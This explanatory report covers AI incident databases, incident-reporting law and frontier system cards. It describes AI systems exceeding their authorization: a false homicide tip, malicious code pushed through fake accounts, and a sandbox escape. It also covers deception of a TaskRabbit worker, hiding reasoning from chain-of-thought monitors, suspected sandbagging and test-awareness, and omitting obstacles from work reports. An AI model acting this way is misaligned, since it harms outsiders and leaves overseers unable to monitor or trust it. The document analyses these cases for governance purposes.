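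Several popular fairness toolkits spread the metric. Watkins and colleagues counted at least 600,000 downloads of the toolkits they examined, though downloads don't show how many people relied on the 80 percent threshold. One toolkit described it as "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC," the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Microsoft's Fairlearn avoided both the legal name and the threshold. Watkins and colleagues found a data scientist who looked there for a threshold, couldn't find one, and took the 80 percent figure from IBM's toolkit.

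The confusion persists in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), which calls the four-fifths rule the "dominant legal test" for adverse impact in the United States. The paper also defines a measure that compares how often qualified people in each group are selected. The invented hiring tool would show no difference between groups on that measure, but it would fail the four-fifths rule.

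Lawyers also disagree about the legal meaning. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the 1978 guidelines were unconstitutional because they pressured employers to make decisions based on race. In its view, selection procedures are presumed to be job-related, and disparate impact matters only as evidence of likely intentional discrimination. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, defends the older approach in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. She writes that the legal question for any screening device is "does it actually measure what the job requires?"

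An employer's lawyer who accepts the Justice Department's view may see little legal risk in a ratio of 0.67, while a lawyer for the rejected applicants may see the start of a case. The opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind courts, and Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the agency's proposal to rescind the guidelines had gone to the White House for review. If they are rescinded, a toolkit with 0.8 written into its code will still apply that threshold until somebody edits it.

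Watkins and colleagues want computer scientists to stop calling the metric "disparate impact." Lasser-Chere and colleagues go further, offering replacements for many common terms, such as "output selection" for an agent's "decision." They admit that their new terms carry assumptions too, and that companies can't simply drop words that have a settled legal meaning, so they recommend recording which internal term corresponds to which legal one.

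That record would probably help more than the new words, which people could misread just as easily. For "bias," the engineer can avoid much of the problem by giving the lawyer the table instead of the sentence "we found no bias." The lawyer can then work out the ratio herself and ask who decided that only 200 people in group B were qualified.

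## Incident databases

An incident database records actual cases, unlike a risk taxonomy, which can include a harm that nobody has suffered yet. The records are meant to help other developers avoid repeating those cases, but a lawyer might also use them to argue that a company should have known about a danger.

The idea comes from aviation. After a plane crash in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board recovers the flight recorders, works out the probable cause and recommends changes. Lawyers can't use the Board's report as evidence in a suit for damages. Since 1976, NASA has run a separate system for near misses, where pilots, controllers and mechanics can report their own mistakes in confidence. NASA removes the names, and the aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. People therefore have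 a reason to report events that nobody else noticed.

Aviation was the explicit model for the AI Incident Database, which Sean McGregor started with sponsorship from the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit founded by technology companies. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), the database is intended mainly for product managers, risk officers and engineers. Its editors have no power to demand a company's logs or to offer immunity to anyone who admits a mistake. In the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, the database's team noted that the US aviation accident database had received decades of public and private investment, and acknowledged that their own was missing many incidents.

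### From news story to incident number

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and most reports are news articles. An editor then decides whether the report describes a new incident or one that already has an incident number. The founding paper, *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), explains that all reports of the same incident share a number and that the first person to submit the incident gets the credit.

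Keeping several reports of the same event makes it easier to find, because different writers describe it in different words. An engineer who searches for "false positive" and a lawyer who searches for "wrongful arrest" are more likely to find the same case if the database holds both a technical article and a court story. The original design also gave incidents numbers instead of titles, partly because companies and nonprofits would have struggled to agree on titles but could all accept a number.

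The definition of an incident is also undemanding. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) quotes the editors' guide, which defines an incident as any "alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" in which an AI system is "implicated." The editors don't have to establish that the AI system caused the harm, or even that the harm occurred. A court would have to settle both questions, but waiting for court rulings would put the database years behind.

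Some events resemble an earlier incident so closely that they add little as separate entries. In the database, these are called variants. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) describes them as sharing the causes, harms and system characteristics of an incident already on file, and proposes software to help editors match new reports with old incidents. Other teams can then classify the incidents under their own taxonomies, so one incident may have several sets of labels. Similarly, the Berkeley museum kept a loose common record that particular groups put to stricter uses.

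The editors have found some incidents hard to classify. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents and two taxonomies applied to them. It found that some recurring patterns of incidents are structurally ambiguous, and concluded that editors can't avoid uncertainty about an incident's cause, severity, extent of harm and technical details. They therefore need procedures that still work when these facts are missing.

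Incidents can be hard to count. If a bank's chatbot gives 500 customers the same wrong advice over three months, an editor could record one incident or 500, and could date it from the first bad answer or from the day a newspaper reported it. An engineer might prefer one entry because there is one fault to fix, while a lawyer representing the customers might prefer 500. Either choice is defensible, but a researcher comparing yearly totals needs to know which one the editors made.

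### Two other collections

The AIAAIC Repository ("AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies") also relies mainly on news and trade media and takes submissions from the public, but its scope is wider. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) reports that the repository covers matters such as job losses, environmental damage and misleading marketing, and that it held 1,009 incidents and 411 broader "issues" in September 2024. The AI Incident Database had 874 incidents in January 2025. These totals aren't comparable as measures of thoroughness because the two collections count different things.

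The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), is more automated and uses language models to sort events. It classes an event as an incident if an AI system's development, use or malfunction directly or indirectly leads to one of a specified set of harms, and as a hazard if the event could plausibly lead to an incident but has not. The AI Incident Database groups harms and near harms together, so anyone comparing the two databases' totals has to decide whether to include the OECD's hazards.

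The OECD also published a common reporting framework in February 2025 for governments and organizations that want to collect comparable reports. Unlike the monitor, which is a repository, the framework is a standardized form with 29 items, seven of them mandatory. A country that adopts it could ask developers for details that rarely appear in the press, such as the model's version or the data it used. But the framework is voluntary, so the mandatory items bind only those who agree to fill in the form.

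### What the law counts as an incident

Legislators have written much narrower definitions, presumably because the reports are compulsory. The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" by its results. An AI system's failure must lead, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
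- serious harm to property or the environment

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. It has four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or tampering with or theft of them, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage
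- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

The deception clause is the only one in either list that clearly covers a near miss.

| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider | The market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure disruption or a widespread infringement |
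| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | The model's developer | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; the voluntary code of practice sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California's SB 53 | The frontier developer | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| SB 53, imminent danger of death or serious injury | The frontier developer | An appropriate authority, such as the police | 24 hours |

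In September 2025, the European Commission issued draft guidance on incident reporting for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing. The Act originally required this reporting from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems. The reporting duty for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later.

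The 15-day limits run from when the company learns of an incident, not from when it happens. This is fair to a company that could not have known, but it also means a company with poor monitoring may have less to report.

### A false tip in Philadelphia

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a police site, where the model submitted a form indicating that it might have information about an unsolved killing. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the police learned of this only when Anthropic told them. They then found the tip in the site's records, where it was marked as spam and nobody had forwarded it to them.

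Anthropic notified the Philadelphia police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). That was 81 days after the tip. *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026) reports that police officials later met with the company's representatives.

On October 9, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which sorts these actions into four categories. The tip fits the category for sensitive forms that Claude submitted on real websites when it should not have. The other three cover running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, getting around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to evade a web tool's limits. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world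 impact" and withheld the names of the organizations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

The company attributed most of the behavior to "persistence," in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. This seems to describe the Philadelphia tip poorly, because the model's task was to invent something to do on a webpage and do it, and it apparently succeeded. An engineer might look for the fault in the task, which sent a model to random live websites without excluding police forms.

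The collections and laws would treat the tip very differently:

| Scheme | Would it cover the tip? | Likely label |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Probably | Incident, as a near harm, or a variant of a similar case |
| AIAAIC Repository | Probably | Incident |
| OECD monitor | Probably | Hazard |
| EU AI Act | No | None |
| California's SB 53 | No | None |

The tip would count as a "near harm" in the AI Incident Database if an editor accepted that a false lead could have hurt a grieving family or wasted detectives' time. AIAAIC collects controversies as well as incidents, so the absence of a victim should matter less there. The tip looks like a hazard under the OECD's definitions, since the spam filter caught it before it could do any harm. But the OECD monitor's software might still classify a dramatic news story about a murder inquiry as an incident.

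None of these three classifications requires anyone to act. The two laws would, but neither applies. The tip reached an American website and led to none of the results on the EU's list. The incident doesn't fit California's list either, because nobody was hurt and the only clause about deception covers a model that deceives its developer, while Haiku 4.5 deceived, or tried to deceive, the police. SB 53 also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and a small model like Haiku may fall below that.

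A worse outcome would have changed some of these answers, though SB 53 still would not have covered the case. If the tip had named a real man and detectives had questioned him, the OECD would probably have labeled it an "incident." If this had happened in France and he had spent a night in a cell, a lawyer could at least have argued that the EU's fundamental-rights clause applied.

So neither law required Anthropic to report the tip as an incident. The company told the police anyway, briefed the White House on the cases involving American government agencies, and notified each agency. It also said it was changing its training. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut off live web access for internal evaluations, which would have prevented the tip.

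The federal government may now expect more than either law requires. The cases included 20 incomplete visa applications that Anthropic's agents submitted to the State Department in May and August, after practice websites failed to load. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that the White House's AI task force responded by telling companies to disclose unauthorized agent behavior immediately, and called this "not optional." The Philadelphia tip would clearly fall under that demand. But the demand is not a statute, and a company's lawyer would want to know what counts as "unauthorized" and what happens to a company that doesn't disclose.

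### Two analyses of one test

Outsiders can compare two detailed accounts of a more serious event that same July. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running an exercise to measure how well several models could hack a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems on July 28. Some of the models had acted against real people and organizations outside the exercise. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer did not accept the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

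AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses on October 23. They had agreed that a few researchers on each side could read the full transcripts, while a larger group saw redacted ones. The two teams discussed their findings as they worked. AISI is also giving the transcripts to METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, for a third review.

AISI and Anthropic agree on the basic facts, although their numbers look different at first. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) recounts that AISI reviewed 122 runs and found unsanctioned actions in ten. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives nine runs out of 43 because it covers only Mythos 5. The editors' counting problem recurs here, since AISI gave the whole affair one incident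 number, but someone else could reasonably count two incidents, ten or 19.

Both organizations also report that AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and that the models ran without their usual cyber safeguards. AISI accepted some of the blame, writing that, to some degree, "our evaluation design choices and specific configurations enabled the behaviour". This admission is useful because AISI was investigating its own test as well as Anthropic's model.

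Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty," while AISI concentrated on how the model justified its actions. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the worst run in a simulation and edited the model's summary of its earlier work. They inserted up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, or that the model was on the real internet. With all 16 included, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person, but it continued the attack in every sample. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

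Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning." The model often gave bad reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated, a conclusion that would allow it to continue. All the clearly invalid reasons they found supported that conclusion. They add that their evidence for the cause is indirect.

The sharpest disagreement is over why newer models behaved better in testing. AISI ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios, and Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs. Its successor Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3 percent, and the newer Claude Opus 5.5 never did. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organizations disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 raised the possibility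 of a test of its alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend, in only 2 percent of runs. The newer Anthropic models were much more likely to suspect such a test, so the researchers could not confidently credit the improvement to better alignment.

A regulator deciding whether Anthropic has fixed the problem would need to know which explanation is right. The new figures are reassuring if training changed the models' behavior, but if the models behave well because they recognize the test, the figures are weak evidence of how the models would behave in a customer's network. AISI can't settle this alone because it lacks information about how Anthropic trained the models. Anthropic has that information but also has a commercial interest in the answer.

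In the dispute over counting curves, two groups reached their numbers by separate methods. AISI and Anthropic, by contrast, worked from the same transcripts and talked throughout, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked independently. Their disagreement is still useful because it gives a reader with no technical training a specific question to ask both.

### What the databases miss

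A collection built from news stories can only include what reporters find out. No reporter could easily have found the Philadelphia tip before October, because it was in a spam folder and the police didn't know about it. AISI found its incident because its own staff were watching network traffic.

Even companies with complete records can miss incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into outside systems during tests. The company scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in July. In August, while assembling material for METR, it noticed that it had overlooked a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. These contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million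 flagged by a first scan, and found nothing else as serious.

Preparing for METR's review exposed a gap in the company's search before METR had reached any conclusion. An editor who works from press reports has no comparable way to prompt a company to search again.

Automated monitoring may also miss incidents. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behavior in one of the company's incidents, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified. If nobody at the company notices an event, it won't reach a regulator or a newspaper.

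*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* concludes that, with so much underreporting, even a database that overcounts some incidents probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm. That seems right, but a lower bound is a poor guide to trends. Recorded incidents could rise because AI is doing more damage, more people are using it, or journalists have become more interested. The founding paper recognized that the most heavily reported incidents tend to be more damaging or sensational. Near misses are usually not damaging or sensational, though aviation's experience suggests they are among the most useful events to study.

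The clearest documented uses of the databases are in research. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) interviewed and surveyed developers who build products on other people's models, then compared their concerns with all 874 incidents in the AI Incident Database. The researchers, not the developers, consulted the database. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* describes the database as an increasingly important resource for governance as well as research, and cites a study of how incident records shape governance. An example of a regulator opening an investigation or an engineer changing a product because of an entry would be stronger evidence of use outside research.

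The founding paper anticipated a more modest use, in which an employee who thinks a product is dangerous sends colleagues a link to a similar case and argues that the same thing could happen to them. This may well happen often without leaving any public trace.

SB 53 borrows part of aviation's approach. It exempts companies' incident reports from California's public-records law and requires the Office of Emergency Services to publish anonymized summaries each year from 2027. Confidentiality may make companies more candid, but it also keeps the details out of public databases. The law also covers few near misses, so a company that finds another false tip in its logs can still decide whether to tell anyone.

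## System cards for frontier models

A company that finds a near miss can also report it in a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes how an outside tester saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed-off computing environment meant to contain it, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low severity and wrote that it was reporting it for transparency. Few people are likely to come across the account, because it takes up about one page of a document of more than 200 pages that also covers biological weapons, hacking, honesty, the model's possible welfare and its mathematics scores.

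### From Instagram to GPT-4

*Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) traces the system card to a proposal called "System-Level Transparency," in which Meta argued that risk comes from the whole chain of data, model and product. Meta's system cards had a different purpose from those for frontier models. The 22 it published about Facebook and Instagram explain to ordinary users which signals affect what they see and how to change it.

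OpenAI published the *GPT-4 System Card*, a report on the model's dangers, in March 2023. More than 50 outside experts had looked for ways the model could do harm. In one well-known test, the model got a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA for it by claiming to have a vision impairment. Readers could see what the testers had tried, but OpenAI did not yet measure its models against limits it had set in advance.

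OpenAI later adopted its Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic its Responsible Scaling Policy. Both policies set thresholds for dangerous abilities and require stronger safeguards once a model crosses one. Companies then began using system cards to announce which thresholds a model had reached. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card*, from July 2025, reports that the company decided to treat the product as "High capability" in biology and chemistry and turned on the safeguards for that level.

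The cards also grew longer. Bike4Mind's archive page *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* lists Anthropic's June 2026 card at 319 pages. OpenAI now publishes its cards both as PDFs and as websites with dozens of linked sections.

A model card describes a trained model, while a system card also covers the filters, monitoring and access rules around it. Sidhpurwala and colleagues compare the model to an engine, which can't go anywhere without the rest of the car. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards and access rules. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, but organizations must apply for Mythos, which has looser ones. A card that covered only the model's weights would therefore describe the two products identically.

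In a frontier system card, the company also argues that the release is acceptable. The company wrote the policy, chose and ran most of the tests, and judged the results, so it matters which parts of the argument someone else can check.

### From a test to a release

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a related model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on November 17, 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published the same day, covers both. A central claim is that Astra has enough biological knowledge to be dangerous but is safe to release with the right safeguards.

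The 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework had two levels for biological and chemical risk. A model was "High" if it could give a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, and "Critical" if, for example, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, tested Astra before its release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) explains that OpenAI provided several variants of the model. One had the full set of production safeguards. Another lacked the classifiers, which are separate filters that block dangerous requests, but was still trained to refuse them. A third had neither protection, so SecureBio could measure what the model could do.

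The model scored about 61 percent on a test of practical virology, far above the expert baseline of 21.6 percent. SecureBio left out questions the model refused to answer, so the score measures the model's knowledge rather than what a member of the public could get from it. SecureBio also tested whether the model could help someone evade DNA suppliers' screening for dangerous orders. The variant without safeguards scored 69.8 percent, slightly below the 72.8 percent of its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Overall, SecureBio found mixed changes rather than a big jump in ability.

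With the classifiers off, earlier OpenAI models had refused every request in the screening test, but the new model refused only 2.1 percent. In some cases it replaced the dangerous DNA sequence with a harmless one and kept helping. SecureBio warned that this help could still be useful to someone with a dangerous sequence. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request.

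The production version's classifiers had blocked every request all along. But someone may find a way around them, and OpenAI may turn them off for trusted customers, so it was useful for the model itself to refuse too.

| Step | What happened | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Test | SecureBio asked several variants for help in evading DNA screening | SecureBio chose its own methods; the public can read them but can't obtain the variants |
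| Result | Without classifiers, refusals rose from 2.1% to 100% after OpenAI's update | SecureBio saw both results |
| Judgment | OpenAI rated the model High in biology, not Critical | Readers can compare published scores with the threshold, but OpenAI decides how to weigh them |
| Release | OpenAI released the model with its production safeguards | Anyone can test the product, but not the discussion that led to the decision |

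In this case, an outsider found a fault and the developer fixed it before releasing the model. The evidence on model cards includes no example this clear. SecureBio got access on October 26, delivered preliminary findings four days later and sent its final report on November 13, four days before the release. It published a summary on December 2.

The fix may be narrower than the perfect score suggests. OpenAI knew which behavior SecureBio had complained about, so the second result is good evidence that the model now refuses the requests in that test, but weaker evidence that it refuses dangerous requests nobody had tried. SecureBio also depended on OpenAI for access. Someone with an ordinary account would have seen the classifiers block everything and had no reason to suspect a problem.

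The judgment that the model fell short of Critical is harder to check. Mowshowitz has written many long critical readings of system cards. In one of them, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), he notes that the model did slightly worse than before on the tests for the High level and slightly better on those for Critical. He doubts that it deserves the Critical rating but isn't certain. One of his worries is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

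### Three readers of the same ratings

The card states the ratings in two short paragraphs. Both models are Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, but only Astra is High in "AI self-improvement," the ability to speed up AI research.

A safety researcher would first look for reasons to distrust the tests behind each rating. OpenAI gives one in the same card, reporting that Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognizing when it was being tested. The same problem made AISI cautious about the newer Claude models' good results. Mowshowitz expects such tests to become more misleading as models improve, so he reads similar alignment scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground.

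OpenAI has tied each rating to safeguards, which makes the rating a little like a promise. A regulator would probably care more about whether OpenAI kept that promise than about whether "High" is scientifically exact. The regulator could ask for evidence that the safeguards were running on November 17 and for the name of the person who decided they were good enough. The ratings may also matter for legally required reports.

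Journalists need to find the news, and the day after the release, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) led with the self-improvement rating. That was reasonable because no model OpenAI had released to the public had been rated High in self-improvement before, whereas GPT-6 Astra had already reached Critical in cybersecurity. But a reader who didn't know OpenAI's scale could easily miss that "High" is the lower of its two levels.

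The earlier card for GPT-6 Astra got a more dramatic headline. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) condensed that card into seven points, including better alignment, stronger resistance to misuse and safer behavior in workplaces. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write before answering. The fifth point was a setback for this monitoring, because GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor at keeping incriminating information out of its chain of thought. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) put this finding in its headline, as an admission that the model "is better at hiding."

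The headline isn't wrong, but OpenAI's findings came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade the monitors. A safety researcher would want to know that before deciding how worried to be. The headline was also useful because it drew attention to the only one of the seven points that reported a decline in safety.

### Scores and thresholds

Anthropic's system cards show how much judgment it can take to decide whether a score means a model has crossed a threshold. The company's higher biology threshold, CB-2, is for models that can functionally replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. For the Fable 5.2 card, published in November 2026, teams used the model on difficult biology and chemistry problems for up to 16 hours. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. In a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants thought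 they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports written with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz agrees, but he wants to know what result would have changed the company's conclusion. This seems the right question to ask about any threshold. If the estimate had been 30 days and the best feasibility score 5, an outsider could not say with confidence what Anthropic would have decided.

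A test score within the range set for a threshold may not show whether a model has reached that threshold. Anthropic tested how well Mythos 5.1 could run an online influence campaign, using a variant without the usual safety training. The score fell within the range associated with the company's "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated (too easy to measure further progress) and because the targets were simulated people. Both reasons are sensible, but Anthropic must have known beforehand that the targets were simulated, and that would have made a low score hard to trust too.

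The sharpest dispute is about how much models contribute to AI research. In the September card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic wrote that the model remained well below the company's human researchers and was speeding up its work only in line with existing trends. It added that tests by METR, the independent evaluator, were consistent with this.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR then spent 11 weeks on the question, reviewing internal performance data and staff surveys and interviewing about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively credited AI with about 80 percent of the acceleration. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

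METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Four days later, Anthropic released a newer model, Fable 5.2, and decided that it had not triggered the company's autonomy threshold for this kind of risk. Mowshowitz strongly objected to that decision, though he accepted most of the other judgments in the model's system card.

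Outsiders can't settle the argument because they have to rely on METR's description of evidence they can't see. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other AI developers. METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them, so readers at least know what they are being asked to take on trust.

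Eight days after Anthropic decided that Fable 5.2 had not crossed its threshold, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High in self-improvement. The companies use different thresholds and tests, so a regulator comparing the two cards can't conclude from the ratings alone that OpenAI's model is better at AI research. It may be, or OpenAI may have been quicker to say that a model had crossed a line. Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for admitting that its model had crossed its threshold.

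### What the cards leave out

A long system card can still leave some readers' questions unanswered. In Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1, the general description of the training data and process takes up less than a page, the assessment of the model's welfare 27 pages, and the capability results about 40. A lawyer who wanted to know whether the company had used a particular newspaper's archive would learn only that the data included public and private sources.

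Wan, Klyman and colleagues found a similar gap across the industry in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scores companies from 0 to 100 on what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies revealed least about their training data, their computing power and what happened once people used their models. Some of the fall may be due to changes in the index, which added questions and scored several companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, for the first time.

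The index measures disclosure, so IBM's score doesn't mean its models are safer than anyone else's. But it does suggest that more disclosure is possible. The large developers that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but have little reason to aim for a top score.

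System cards are also hard to compare. Sidhpurwala and colleagues point out that the cards have no standard structure, and that Microsoft publishes similar information in "Transparency Notes" while Google relies on model cards. The *AI Transparency Atlas* study counted 947 different section names in the documents for five frontier models and 100 models on Hugging Face.

Comparisons over time are difficult even within one company. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns readers that they should generally not compare its safety scores directly with those in earlier cards, because the company's policies, graders and test questions change. OpenAI had also dropped two older tests of resistance to malicious instructions because recent models did too well on them. It is reasonable to replace a test that every model passes, but an outsider who wants to know whether OpenAI's models have become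 safer over two years has to rely on the comparisons OpenAI chooses to include.

The company can also change the card after publishing it. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card on September 3 and had added six entries to its change log by September 29. It corrected health scores that had come from a misconfigured test. It also expanded its discussion of the alignment tests' limitations, adding that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting. Someone who read the card only on the first day would have missed that caution. The log is good practice, but it also records that OpenAI removed a chart "to reduce confusion," and a reader would need an old copy of the card to evaluate that reason.

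Long documents written in a hurry normally need corrections. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 had a change log within two days of publication, mostly for small errors such as the wrong model's name on some figures.

A change in judgment can matter more than new figures. Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 assessed the model partly by comparing it with Fable 5, whose alignment risk the company had rated "very low." By September Anthropic had raised that rating to "low," citing uncertainty after the incidents in its cybersecurity tests. A customer who relied on the July card would need to notice that the comparison model was now rated riskier.

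Some models have no card on the day of release. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card and told the news site TechCrunch that the model was not a frontier model. That description may have been fair, but the company was deciding for itself which of its products needed a safety report.

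### Whether the process can stop a release

Crossing a threshold does not normally stop a release, but it can set conditions for one. GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, which means that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it after tightening the isolation of its systems, encrypting the model's files and monitoring all uses involving tools.

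OpenAI was changing the conditions as the model approached them. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced that Astra might reach the Critical level, based on preliminary evidence. The same day, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. A policy written before such a model exists will probably need revision once someone builds one. But a company that can revise its limits just as it reaches them is not bound by them as it would be by a law or a contract.

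Even so, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a July incident involving Hugging Face showed that isolated computing environments alone could not contain them, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The GPT-6 Astra card also describes alignment tests that can block a model before OpenAI's own staff use it widely.

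OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but Reuters reported on September 28, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that the company had shelved it. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. According to the *Journal*, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorized.

So internal tests can lead a company to stop a product it had planned to sell, presumably at some cost. But the company stopped GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behavior in alignment tests, not because a dangerous ability reached one of the framework's thresholds. Companies publish system cards when they release models, so the public tends to learn least about the models that fail.

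GPT-6.2 Astra came out seven weeks after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI reported that it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. A regulator would want to compare its scores with those of the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Without the shelved model's scores, it is hard to tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra passed comfortably or only just.

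In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated September 28, OpenAI proposes producing some of the evidence earlier. Developers would need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI's goal is for this documentation to become a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument about risk used in aviation and nuclear power. Such documentation could give outsiders more influence than a system card does, but only if one of them could read it and refuse permission to continue the run.

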